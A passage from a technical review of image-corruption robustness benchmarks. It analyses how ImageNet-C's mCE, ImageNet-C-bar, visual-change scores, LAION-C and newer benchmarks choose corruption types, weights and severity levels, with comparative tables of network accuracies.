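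Five of the clusters are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions. The remaining cluster is a mixture whose members overlap much less. As a check, 21 models were tested on each of the 40 corruptions. Their accuracy losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same cluster and 0.10 for two from different clusters.

Next they generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of six settings of $n$ and $k$, where a benchmark had $k$ corruptions from each of $n$ clusters. For every benchmark they correlated the 21 models' average accuracy drops with their drops on five test sets of real or hand-made pictures. ImageNet-A contains images that ResNet-50 models get wrong, ImageNet-R has artistic renditions and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original ImageNet collection process, and ObjectNet shows objects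 from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two clusters to 0.694 with three and 0.716 with all six. It was higher still in larger benchmarks, at 0.740 with two corruptions from each of the six clusters and 0.748 with three from each.

Benchmarks with two corruptions from each cluster had an average correlation of 0.740. Swapping corruptions until some clusters were overrepresented lowered the average, which fell to 0.680 for the most lopsided benchmarks, with seven corruptions from one cluster and one from each of the other five. Balance therefore matters, but even an extreme imbalance lowers the correlation by only 0.06.

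The table compares the 18-corruption balanced benchmarks with ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, in the order the paper names them. For ImageNet-P, the correlation uses how often a model's answers change rather than its drop in accuracy.

| Natural test set | Balanced, six clusters with three each | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
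| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The balanced benchmarks predict better than both older ones on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Both older benchmarks predict better on ImageNet-V2, and slightly better on ObjectNet. The paper does not explain the ImageNet-V2 result. On average, a benchmark of only six corruptions, one from each cluster, predicts slightly better than ImageNet-C with fifteen (0.716 against 0.702).

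I would not put much weight on these averages. With 21 models, a correlation near 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, though comparing benchmarks on the same models removes some of that uncertainty. The average also weights the five natural test sets equally, the same kind of choice the paper criticizes in ImageNet-C. Someone who expected new images to resemble ImageNet-V2 would keep the original benchmark. The models' clean accuracies differ, so their accuracy drops aren't strictly comparable. The trends with the number of clusters and with balance are more convincing, because they come from thousands of benchmarks tested on the same models and test sets.

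### Ten types chosen to be different

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether methods that do well on ImageNet-C also do well on corruptions unlike those in it. Excluding the test corruptions from training may not be enough to make a test fair. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on images altered by one kind of transformation at a time, none of them motion blur. Those trained on geometric alterations, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than the ordinary network. Several shifted copies of an image, overlaid, look a lot like a blur.

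The paper that introduced the ImageNet-C-bar benchmark measures the similarity of corruptions by feeding images to a network trained without special augmentation and recording the average change each corruption causes in the network's last internal layer. Two corruptions are similar if they cause similar changes. ImageNet-C-bar is made of corruptions that are far from those of ImageNet-C by this measure.

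The researchers started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths. They grouped these strengths into sets of five whose spread of errors roughly matched ImageNet-C's for a baseline network. They then sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each and kept only those on which the baseline's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without that limit, the search would mostly have picked the most severe distortions. For each candidate, they calculated the average distance from its corruptions to their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C. The new benchmark consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance over repeated runs, including plasma noise, a checkerboard pattern, concentric sine waves, sparkles and the rippling distortion of light through water.

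This procedure was fixed before the augmentation methods' results were examined. The table gives average errors, not normalized by a baseline model, on images corrupted in memory. All the networks are ResNet-50s. Patch Gaussian is the noise method of Lopes, Yin and colleagues.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C-bar |
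|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method keeps some of its ImageNet-C gain on the new benchmark, but the share varies a lot. Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth and AutoAugment about two thirds. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by about 1 on the new benchmark. AugMix also overtakes ANT, which it already led on the seven less overlapping types of ImageNet-C. The two best methods on ImageNet-C are still the two best.

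Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. These models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, so the new benchmark isn't simply harder. The researchers take this as further evidence that the augmentation methods lose ground because the new corruptions don't resemble their training images. Selection probably contributes too, because augmentation methods get published and compared when they do well on ImageNet-C, and part of their advantage should therefore disappear on any new test, whether or not its corruptions resemble the training images. But selection can't easily explain why Patch Gaussian, which adds noise, lost 7.3 points while AutoAugment, which mixes many kinds of alteration, lost only 0.7.

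Average scores on the new benchmark also depend on which corruption types it includes. ANT improves on the baseline by 33 points on blue noise, which the benchmark's paper acknowledges is conceptually similar to impulse noise despite the large measured distance. That one type accounts for 3.3 of ANT's 3.8 points of average gain. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would lose almost all of their gains, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4% for the baseline.

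Mintun and colleagues suggest holding back some corruption types for a final test, as is done with data. They say the four extra types that come with ImageNet-C don't work well for this because they are too similar to the other fifteen. A set of deliberately dissimilar types does work, but because its types are chosen for being unusual, it does not represent the pictures a real camera takes.

### Weights from the real world

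A defender of mCE can reply that every weighting involves a judgement about where a network will be used, and that equal weights are at least simple and hard to manipulate. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, but the mCE formula does not include these frequencies, and nobody seems to have measured how common each of the fifteen types is.

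The reply is correct that the overlapping score can't provide the right weights for a known use, since similar corruptions may both be frequent. But equal weights still aren't neutral, because the total weight on each kind of damage depends on how finely the benchmark divides it into types. If the benchmark had one general noise type and separate types for light and heavy rain, the same formula would favour different networks.

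Someone who did know the frequencies $p_c$ should apply them to the raw errors, because the expected error on damaged images is $\sum_c p_c E_c$. Applying them to the corruption errors would in effect divide each frequency by AlexNet's error on that type. The frequencies can make a large difference. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of damaged images when all fifteen types are equally common, about 54% with only the four weather types in equal shares, and about 74% with only the three noises.

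Recent work has mostly refined the list of types and left the weights equal. *VLM-RobustBench* gives 49 types equal weight in its average. It tests 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven, which are either present or absent, once, so one test of a present-or-absent type counts as much as three tests of a graded one. *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse satellite images, defines robustness with a non-zero prevalence for each corruption, such as haze, cloud or sensor noise, as the original definition does. In this field, weather records might make it possible to estimate the prevalences.

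Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, say that benchmarks usually group their corruptions in ad hoc ways. Their taxonomy sorts corruptions by visual effect and by the stage at which they arise, which can be the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing software or the transmission of the image. Defocus blur, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software look alike but have separate causes, and Becker and colleagues point out that they also differ in how likely they are to occur. Grouping corruptions by overlap instead puts blurs together, because networks respond to them in similar ways. Causes would be more useful for estimating frequencies, since it is easier to find out how often a camera moves than how often its pictures look blurred.

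*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes furthest towards choosing corruption types for a particular use. Its tool, DeepBench, gives a language model (GPT-4o by default) a description of the setting and a list of possible corruptions, and the model selects the ones that fit. In effect, the selected types get equal weight and the rest get none. This makes the judgement about deployment explicit, but the selection relies on a language model's prediction of which corruptions occur in the setting rather than on counts from images taken there.

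## Five severity levels without a common scale

An mCE depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes and how strong each one is. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose five settings in advance for each corruption algorithm. For Gaussian noise, the setting controls how far pixel values differ from the original, and for JPEG compression it controls how much detail the file keeps. These quantities have no common unit, so level 3 fog and level 3 noise needn't be equally damaging.

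The same setting can affect two images differently. Brightening, for example, makes objects harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*).

AlexNet's errors show how uneven the severity levels are across corruptions. Its error on impulse noise averages 92.3% over the five levels, so it must be at least 61.5% at every level, because the error at the other four can't exceed 100%. AlexNet therefore does worse at every level of impulse noise than it does on brightness on average (56.5%).

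Dividing by AlexNet's total error makes up for this difference in average difficulty. It can't correct the spacing of the levels, because each corruption type has one divisor for all five levels.

### How spacing can decide a comparison

Suppose the strength of a corruption runs from 0 to 1. Network A misclassifies 20% of the images at strength 0, and its error rises by 6 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in strength. Network B starts at 30% but rises by only 4 points per 0.1, so both networks reach 50% at strength 0.5. The baseline model starts at 40% and rises by 6 points per 0.1. The table compares two ways of placing five severity levels along this range.

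| Strengths of the five levels | A's summed error | B's summed error | Baseline's summed error | A's corruption error | B's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 190 | 210 | 290 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 310 | 290 | 410 | 75.6 | 70.7 |

Network A does better on the mild levels, and network B does better on the harsh ones. The baseline's total rises from 290 to 410, which adjusts for the second set of levels being harder. But no choice of baseline can change which network does better on a single corruption type.

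Very harsh levels also bring the scores closer together. If a network's error rates on four levels add up to 200% and AlexNet's add up to 300%, the corruption error is 67. A fifth level on which both get everything wrong raises it to 75 (300 divided by 400), although that level adds no information about either network. AlexNet's 7.7% average accuracy on impulse noise suggests that some real levels come close to this.

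### Measuring damage by what a viewer could still see

Shen and colleagues replace the level number with an estimate of how much a corruption has changed the picture for a human viewer. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality. VIF relies on statistical models of natural images, of the damage and of the noise in human vision. From these it estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the damaged image, as a fraction of what the viewer could extract from the original. Visual change is then

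$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{VIF})$$

Visual change is 0 for an undamaged picture and 1 when no visual information survives. Visual information fidelity (VIF) exceeds 1 when an alteration improves the picture, and visual change is then set to 0. In one example, visual change is 0.005 for a barely visible layer of frost and 0.71 and 0.96 for two heavier layers.

The resulting score, visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR), is a network's average accuracy when every amount of visual change from 0 to 1 counts equally. To estimate it for one corruption type, Shen and colleagues:

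1. draw a random image and a random setting from the algorithm's whole range, apply the corruption and measure the visual change;
2. repeat this for 50,000 images and sort them into 40 bins by visual change;
3. compute the network's accuracy in each bin that has enough images;
4. fit a smooth curve that starts at the network's clean accuracy and never rises;
5. take the area under the curve.

The number of images in a bin affects the precision of that bin's estimate but not the bin's weight. The ordinary ImageNet-C average weights every image equally, so ranges of visual change with many images dominate the average and ranges with none are left out.

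Shen and colleagues checked how much of the range each test set covers, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. They compared nine corruption types, eight of which are among the fifteen in mCE. The ninth, Gaussian blur, is one of the four extra types.

| Corruption type | Range covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Range covered by random settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
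| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per type, so its gaps come from its settings, not from a shortage of images. (The percentages are all multiples of 1/39 rather than 1/40, probably because the published algorithm reserves its last bin for images with a visual change of exactly 1.) Random settings leave gaps too. The amount of shot or impulse noise grows exponentially with the setting, so evenly spread settings rarely produce faint noise, and the fitted curve has to interpolate across that part of the range.

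ImageNet-C covers different parts of the scale for different corruption types. Its defocus images all fall between about 0.2 and 0.8. Its Gaussian-noise images are nearly all above 0.5, so a network's score on that type depends almost entirely on the harsher half of the range.

This changed the order of two networks among the 21 that Shen and colleagues tested. SIN is a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in other styles, and the related SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but SIN_IN_IN has the higher VCR. Two versions of NoisyMix, another network, are almost tied on the same noise, and VCR puts the newer one ahead. Shen and colleagues attribute both differences to the missing mild half. This explanation fits SIN and SIN_IN_IN well because a network trained partly on ordinary photographs should do better on mildly corrupted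 ones.

One reversal on one corruption type doesn't show how often mCE would change if its levels covered more of the range. The word "bias" also fits only if an even spread over visual change is the right target. The study doesn't show that cameras produce every amount of visual change equally often, and Shen and colleagues accept that other weights would suit other uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for systems in the Arctic.

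### Two scores relative to people

Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to measure how well people recognize images with the same kinds of damage. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on damaged images, covering fourteen corruption types, and about 50,000 on the originals. They had to pass a qualification test and attention checks, and nobody saw the same picture twice. For the networks, the team mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the same 16 categories.

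The obvious next step would be to compute a corruption error with people as the baseline. But a single ratio can hide that a network beats people on some strengths and loses on others. Shen and colleagues therefore compare the two accuracy curves point by point. Write $A^h$ and $A^m$ for the areas under the human and model curves, $A^{h>m}$ for the area by which people lead where they are ahead, and $A^{m>h}$ for the area by which the model leads where it is ahead. The two scores are

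$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}, \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}$$

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the model never does worse than people, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is 0 if it never does better.

Suppose people classify 90% of the images correctly on the milder half of the range and 40% on the harsher half, while a model gets 80% and 50%. Both average 65%, so a corruption error with people as the baseline would be 100. The HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.65, or about 0.92, and the MRSI is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08. Together they show that the model is less accurate than people in one part of the range and more accurate in another.

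On Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The best three were more accurate than people only at visual changes above 0.85, where the noise has destroyed most of what people use to recognize objects. People also outperformed the networks on the other corruption types, by the widest margin on blurs.

The hypothetical case of networks A and B occurs in practice with DeiT-B and DeiT-S, a larger and a smaller vision transformer of the same design, on uniform noise. DeiT-B is more accurate up to a visual change of about 0.8, and then its accuracy drops well below DeiT-S's. DeiT-B has the higher HMRI and DeiT-S the higher MRSI. A benchmark with most of its levels above 0.8 would rank DeiT-S first.

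Shen and colleagues also count how often a network gives the same answer before and after corruption, which doesn't require correct labels. By this measure, three of the 21 networks matched or beat people over the whole range of Gaussian noise. DeiT-B is more accurate on noisy images than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt but changes its answers more often.

A retraining experiment, which Shen and colleagues take as further evidence that ImageNet-C misses part of the gap between networks and people, is less convincing. They trained and tested with the same corruption algorithms, so the networks may simply have learned those kinds of damage. Training on about 12,000 images damaged with random settings raised an ordinary ResNet-50's VCR on glass blur from 0.468 to 0.647 and its HMRI from 0.569 to 0.770. SIN rose from 0.334 to 0.572 on glass blur.

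The human results also show that equal visual change means roughly equal difficulty for people only within groups of similar corruptions. People's accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur, but the curves for noise, blur, frost and brightness begin to fall at different points and with different slopes. Even within the noise group, most networks did better on uniform than on Gaussian noise when the visual change was large, while people did equally well on both.

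### Tuning the strengths until a viewer fails

A benchmark's designers can adjust the strengths of its distortions by measuring how many mistakes they cause, rather than how much they damage the image. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this for six artificial distortions in *LAION-C*. They argue that networks trained on huge image collections from the web have already seen blur, noise and JPEG damage, so ImageNet-C no longer tests them on anything unfamiliar. The new distortions include mosaics of small pictures, stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Applying all six at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes gives 131,040 test images.

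They tuned each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, would do no better than guessing at level 5. With 16 classes, guessing is right about 6% of the time. They chose the other levels so that accuracy would fall gradually. The settings themselves remain as incomparable as those of ImageNet-C. The number of stickers rises from 100 to 1,200, for example, while the mosaic tiles grow from 4 to 28. (Li and colleagues' text describes the mosaic numbers as the size of the grid and their table's caption as the size of the tiles. Only tiles that grow would make the image harder to recognize.)

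The published accuracies of ViT-H, a larger vision transformer, show how difficult the levels are for a model that was not used to set them. The last two columns give the share of its mistakes that comes from levels 4 and 5, calculated from the accuracies, and its accuracy at level 5 after training on the same distortions.

| Distortion | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Mistakes from levels 4 and 5 (%) | Level 5 after training (%) |
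|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 62 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 59 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 95.9 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 64 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 56.6 | 89 | 92.5 |

(The table leaves out geometric shapes and stickers because their published accuracies by level don't match the averages elsewhere in the same paper.)

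At level 3, ViT-H is 36% accurate on mosaics and 95% accurate on the checkerboard, so the tuning did not make a given level equally hard across corruptions for this model. The two harshest levels account for between 59% and 89% of its mistakes, compared with 40% if mistakes were spread evenly. Any score that sums errors over levels, as mCE does, mostly measures errors at those two levels.

A network may fail at a harsh level because the distortion destroyed the information or because the network hasn't learned to use what is left, and the last column helps separate these two causes. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H on more than 336,000 distorted images and raised its level 5 accuracy on vertical lines from 19% to 90%, so most of that information was still there. On mosaics its accuracy reached only 48%, and some of that loss may be unavoidable. They don't recommend this training as a way to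 make networks robust, since it uses the test's own distortions.

For the human comparison, Li and colleagues tested 20 students in a darkened cabin, with a chin rest and a fixed viewing distance, and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds per image, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a small bonus for blocks with more than 90% correct answers. They gave 11,400 answers in total, far fewer than in the online study, but under much better controlled conditions.

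The score is plain accuracy, averaged over the six distortions and five levels, with no baseline model. The best network, EVA-G, scores 67.5%. The average person scores 47.0%. The best human performance is 55.2%, which is the mean of the best person's result on each distortion, so it probably combines several people. Two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, score 54.1% and 50.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 19.9%.

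LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank networks similarly but not identically. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau is 0.66. Tau is the share of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.66 means the benchmarks order about 17% of the 780 pairs differently, or about 130 pairs. Excluding weaker networks probably lowered the agreement, since a very weak network tends to score below a strong one on both benchmarks.

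The disagreement can't be attributed to severity levels alone, because the two benchmarks also differ in their kinds of damage and number of classes (1,000 against 16). The tuning more clearly helps to tell good networks apart. Across nine networks pre-trained on web images, accuracy on LAION-C has a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks of unfamiliar images. Levels that are too easy for current networks bunch their scores together, as levels that were too hard did for older networks.

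### When the mildest level does the most harm

Readers normally assume that accuracy falls from each severity level to the next, although summing over the five levels doesn't require it. *VLM-RobustBench* tests this assumption on models that answer questions about images, using its own low, medium and high strengths for 42 corruption types. For each model and type, it records a violation if the loss of accuracy is larger at low than at medium strength, or larger at medium than at high. It also reports the Spearman correlation between strength and loss, which is 1 when the loss rises at each step and −1 when it falls at each step.

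They found "substantial" violation rates and "weak-to-moderate" correlations, especially on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that rely more on reasoning than on the picture. With three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single swap between neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

The table gives the average accuracy loss for two families of models on MMBench, whose questions depend more on the picture.

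| Corruption type | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, medium | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, medium | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Solarize (inverting bright tones) | 5.47 | 5.00 | 9.03 | 6.88 | 6.68 | 12.93 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 7.23 | 13.36 |
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |
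| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Glass blur lowers both families' scores most at its lowest strength. The Qwen models lose 22 times as many points under low glass blur as under high JPEG compression. Within one family, losses at the "low" level range from 0.2 to 7 points.

The designers fixed the random seeds so that each model always saw the same damaged images, and they argue that the violations therefore reflect real model behaviour. Fixed seeds rule out randomness in the corruption, but not chance in which questions they sampled. They used 869 MMBench questions, so one answer is worth 0.12 points. In 304 of 378 combinations of model and corruption type, low-strength damage lowered the score on that set by at most one point. When losses are this small, a handful of questions can put the levels in the wrong order, and these cases have the same weight as any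 other in a count of violations.

Glass blur lowered accuracy more at low strength than at medium for eight of the nine main models on MMBench and for all nine on MMMU-Pro. Averaged over the nine models, low-strength glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points, the largest loss for any corruption type at that strength.

Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, while these models, like vision transformers in general, read an image in patches. The designers suggest that scrambled patches no longer match what the networks learned. This could explain why glass blur is so harmful, but not why it becomes less harmful as it gets stronger. When a corruption has several parameters, such as how far pixels move and how much smoothing follows, increasing them may not always make it harder for a network.

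A reversed order doesn't affect mCE, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but it undermines a common use of the levels. An engineer who expects only mild blur might check a model at level 1 and assume that the damage won't exceed what the model shows at level 3. For glass blur, that assumption would be wrong for almost every model in the benchmark.

### Two hazes with the same contrast

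Severity is easier to check with an image statistic than with a human experiment. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures, gives each of nine corruptions a measurable quantity, such as average brightness for low light, that has to move in one direction over three severity levels. The check uses the quantity's average on the same 20 images each time. Eight of the nine corruptions pass. Rain has no suitable statistic, because streaks add sharp edges while the accompanying blur removes edges.

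Smoke and dust use the same physical model of haze and the same statistic, RMS contrast, which measures how much brightness varies across a picture. At the strongest level, their contrasts are 0.0475 and 0.0489, and they block similar amounts of light. But on the SARD dataset of staged rescue scenes, YOLOv11, a widely used detector, detects 39.1% of the people in smoke and 5.8% in dust. The simulated dust is brown instead of grey and has coarse grains near the lens, and RMS contrast doesn't measure the colour or shape of those grains.

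Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that difficulty can't be reduced to overall contrast, and they don't use the statistic to compare corruptions. They measured contrast on 20 images from HERIDAL, a different dataset of wilderness seen from higher up, so the two hazes may not match as closely on the SARD images, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

In LAION-C, a second case, geometric shapes and stickers hide similar shares of the object at each level, from 62% at level 1 to 93% at level 5 for shapes and from 66% to 92% for stickers. Averaged over the levels, a vision transformer called ViT-L correctly classifies 55.4% of the images with shapes and 22.4% of those with stickers. BEiT-v2-L, a transformer trained differently, does better on stickers, with 43.8% correct against 11.8% on shapes. Even if the published results mixed up the two labels somewhere, the harder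 distortion would still differ between the two networks, so no statistic of the image alone can set levels that are equally hard for both.

The low-light levels in AegisBench remove 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 photographic stops of exposure, where each stop halves the light. A rescue team can compare these physical units with its own camera's conditions, which it can't do with "level 3". At 4.47 stops, all three detectors in the benchmark find nobody on either dataset, so that level can't be used to rank them.

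A unit also needs the right reference length. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur with the size of the frame, so at the strongest level it smears HERIDAL images over 100 pixels and SARD images over 16. Most people fall within a similar range of pixel sizes in both datasets, so the same level blurs a person far more in HERIDAL. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, avoids this by setting motion blur relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each picture.

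Hasan and Peng also choose rain and snow settings that stay within the contrast, brightness and colour ranges of real bad-weather photographs, and they check the resulting images by eye. They state that their three levels do not imply equal difficulty across corruption types. In their results, averaged over models, datasets and levels, blurring the far part of the scene raises the counting error by 99%, while cast shadows raise it by 12%.

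### What each way of setting levels gives up

The table summarizes what levels have in common under each method, and what the method costs.

| Levels set by | What the levels have in common | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Preset parameters | Their intended order within a type | Any comparison between types |
| An image statistic or physical quantity | An order that anyone can check, sometimes in real units | Equal difficulty, even for similar types |
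| A model of human vision | One scale from 0 to 1 for pixel-level damage | Geometric damage, and equal difficulty between groups of types |
| Human accuracy | Equal difficulty for people | Low cost, and independence from viewing time and from who takes part |
| A reference model's accuracy | Equal difficulty for that model | Independence from that model's strengths and weaknesses |

Using more severity levels doesn't provide a common scale either. Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for networks that keep adjusting to new images as conditions change, uses 20 preset values per parameter instead of five. Shen and colleagues note that it does not measure how much visual change those values cover. Even 20 closely spaced values can all fall in the harsh half of the range.

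VIF can't handle geometric distortion, so elastic transformation, one of the fifteen corruption types in mCE, can't be placed on the visual-change scale. Human testing works for any type of corruption, but its results depend on how the experiment presents the images. Participants in the online study saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and those in the laboratory for 2.5 seconds, so levels matched to one group would probably not suit the other. Human testing also takes a long time. Shen and colleagues shorten it by reusing one noise type's human results for other noises that people can't tell apart from it. Checking whether two types are that similar takes about 5 minutes, compared with more than 5 hours for a full experiment.

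Calibrating to a reference model is the easiest way to equalize difficulty. Mintun and colleagues used a version of this for ImageNet-C-bar, matching a baseline network's average error to its error on ImageNet-C. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had adjusted each corruption type until AlexNet made the same average error on all fifteen, every mCE divisor would be the same, and mCE would rank models the same way as raw mean corruption error. Matching AlexNet's error across types at each of the five levels would also make the spacing between levels consistent, though only for AlexNet.

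Matching AlexNet's error across corruptions would move the dependence on AlexNet from the divisor into the images, where nobody could remove it afterwards. AlexNet has a high error on impulse noise, so bringing that error down to its 56.5% on brightness would require much fainter noise. Some of the levels might be barely visible to people, and a network that resists noise better would gain little advantage from it.

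Readers can change a divisor if a paper reports raw errors, but they can reweight the severity levels only if it reports the error at each level, which takes 75 numbers per network instead of 15. A reader who cares about light damage could then drop levels 4 and 5, and anyone could check whether two networks' error curves cross, as those of DeiT-B and DeiT-S do.

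## Whether the score adds anything to clean accuracy

The 75 error rates measured for a network add information only where its clean error does not already predict them. If clean error determined mCE, testing on 3.75 million corrupted images would be unnecessary.

For the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main results, clean error comes close to fixing it. The clean errors average 31.97% and the mCEs average 89.97. Take each network's distance from both averages. The products of the two distances add up to 426.8, the squared distances in clean error to 355.9, and the squared distances in mCE to 596.4, so the correlation is

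$$r = \frac{426.8}{\sqrt{355.9 \times 596.4}} = 0.93$$

The best-fitting straight line is mCE = 51.6 + 1.20 × clean error. It accounts for 86% of the variation, and its predictions are off by 1 to 5 points for each network. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which have much higher clean errors than the others, strengthen the fit, and without them the correlation is 0.84. These figures are consistent with Hendrycks and Dietterich's view that most of the fall in mCE came from the fall in clean error.

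They also wrote that networks with similar clean errors have fairly similar corruption errors. This is much truer of some corruption types than of others. The correlation between clean error and the rounded corruption errors for each type is 0.995 for brightness, 0.99 for fog and 0.98 for contrast. It is between 0.90 and 0.96 for most of the noises, blurs and weather types, but falls to 0.84 for impulse noise, 0.80 for elastic transformation, 0.78 for JPEG compression, 0.77 for glass blur and 0.63 for pixelation. On pixelated images, VGG-11 and VGG-19 make more mistakes than AlexNet even though their clean errors are far lower, while ResNet-18 makes a fifth fewer than AlexNet.

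For these seven networks, testing on brightened images therefore adds almost no information beyond clean error, while testing on pixelated images adds a good deal. These are the most and least predictable corruption types, respectively, and both carry more than the average weight in mCE.

### DenseNets and ResNeXts

The same paper contains counter-evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested DenseNets, which feed each layer the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block, and ResNeXts, which split each layer into parallel paths. They also tested Multigrid and MSDNet, which process an image at several scales, and CondenseNet, a DenseNet pruned to a small size. The last two columns of the table below compare each network's mCE with the line fitted to the seven older networks.

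| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | mCE predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19+BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 82.6 | −1.0 |
| CondenseNet | 26.3 | 80.8 | – | 83.2 | −2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 80.3 | −3.6 |
| MSDNet | 24.6 | 73.6 | – | 81.1 | −7.5 |
| Multigrid | 24.6 | 73.3 | – | 81.1 | −7.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 82.3 | −8.9 |
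| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 79.1 | −10.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 79.1 | −12.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 76.8 | −14.6 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. Its relative mCE is 12 points lower. Each extra point of clean error lowers relative mCE by about 3.3 points, so DenseNet-121's higher clean error accounts for nearly half of that gap. ResNeXt-50's clean error is a point lower than ResNet-50's, which should raise its relative mCE, but that score is still 16 points lower than ResNet-50's.

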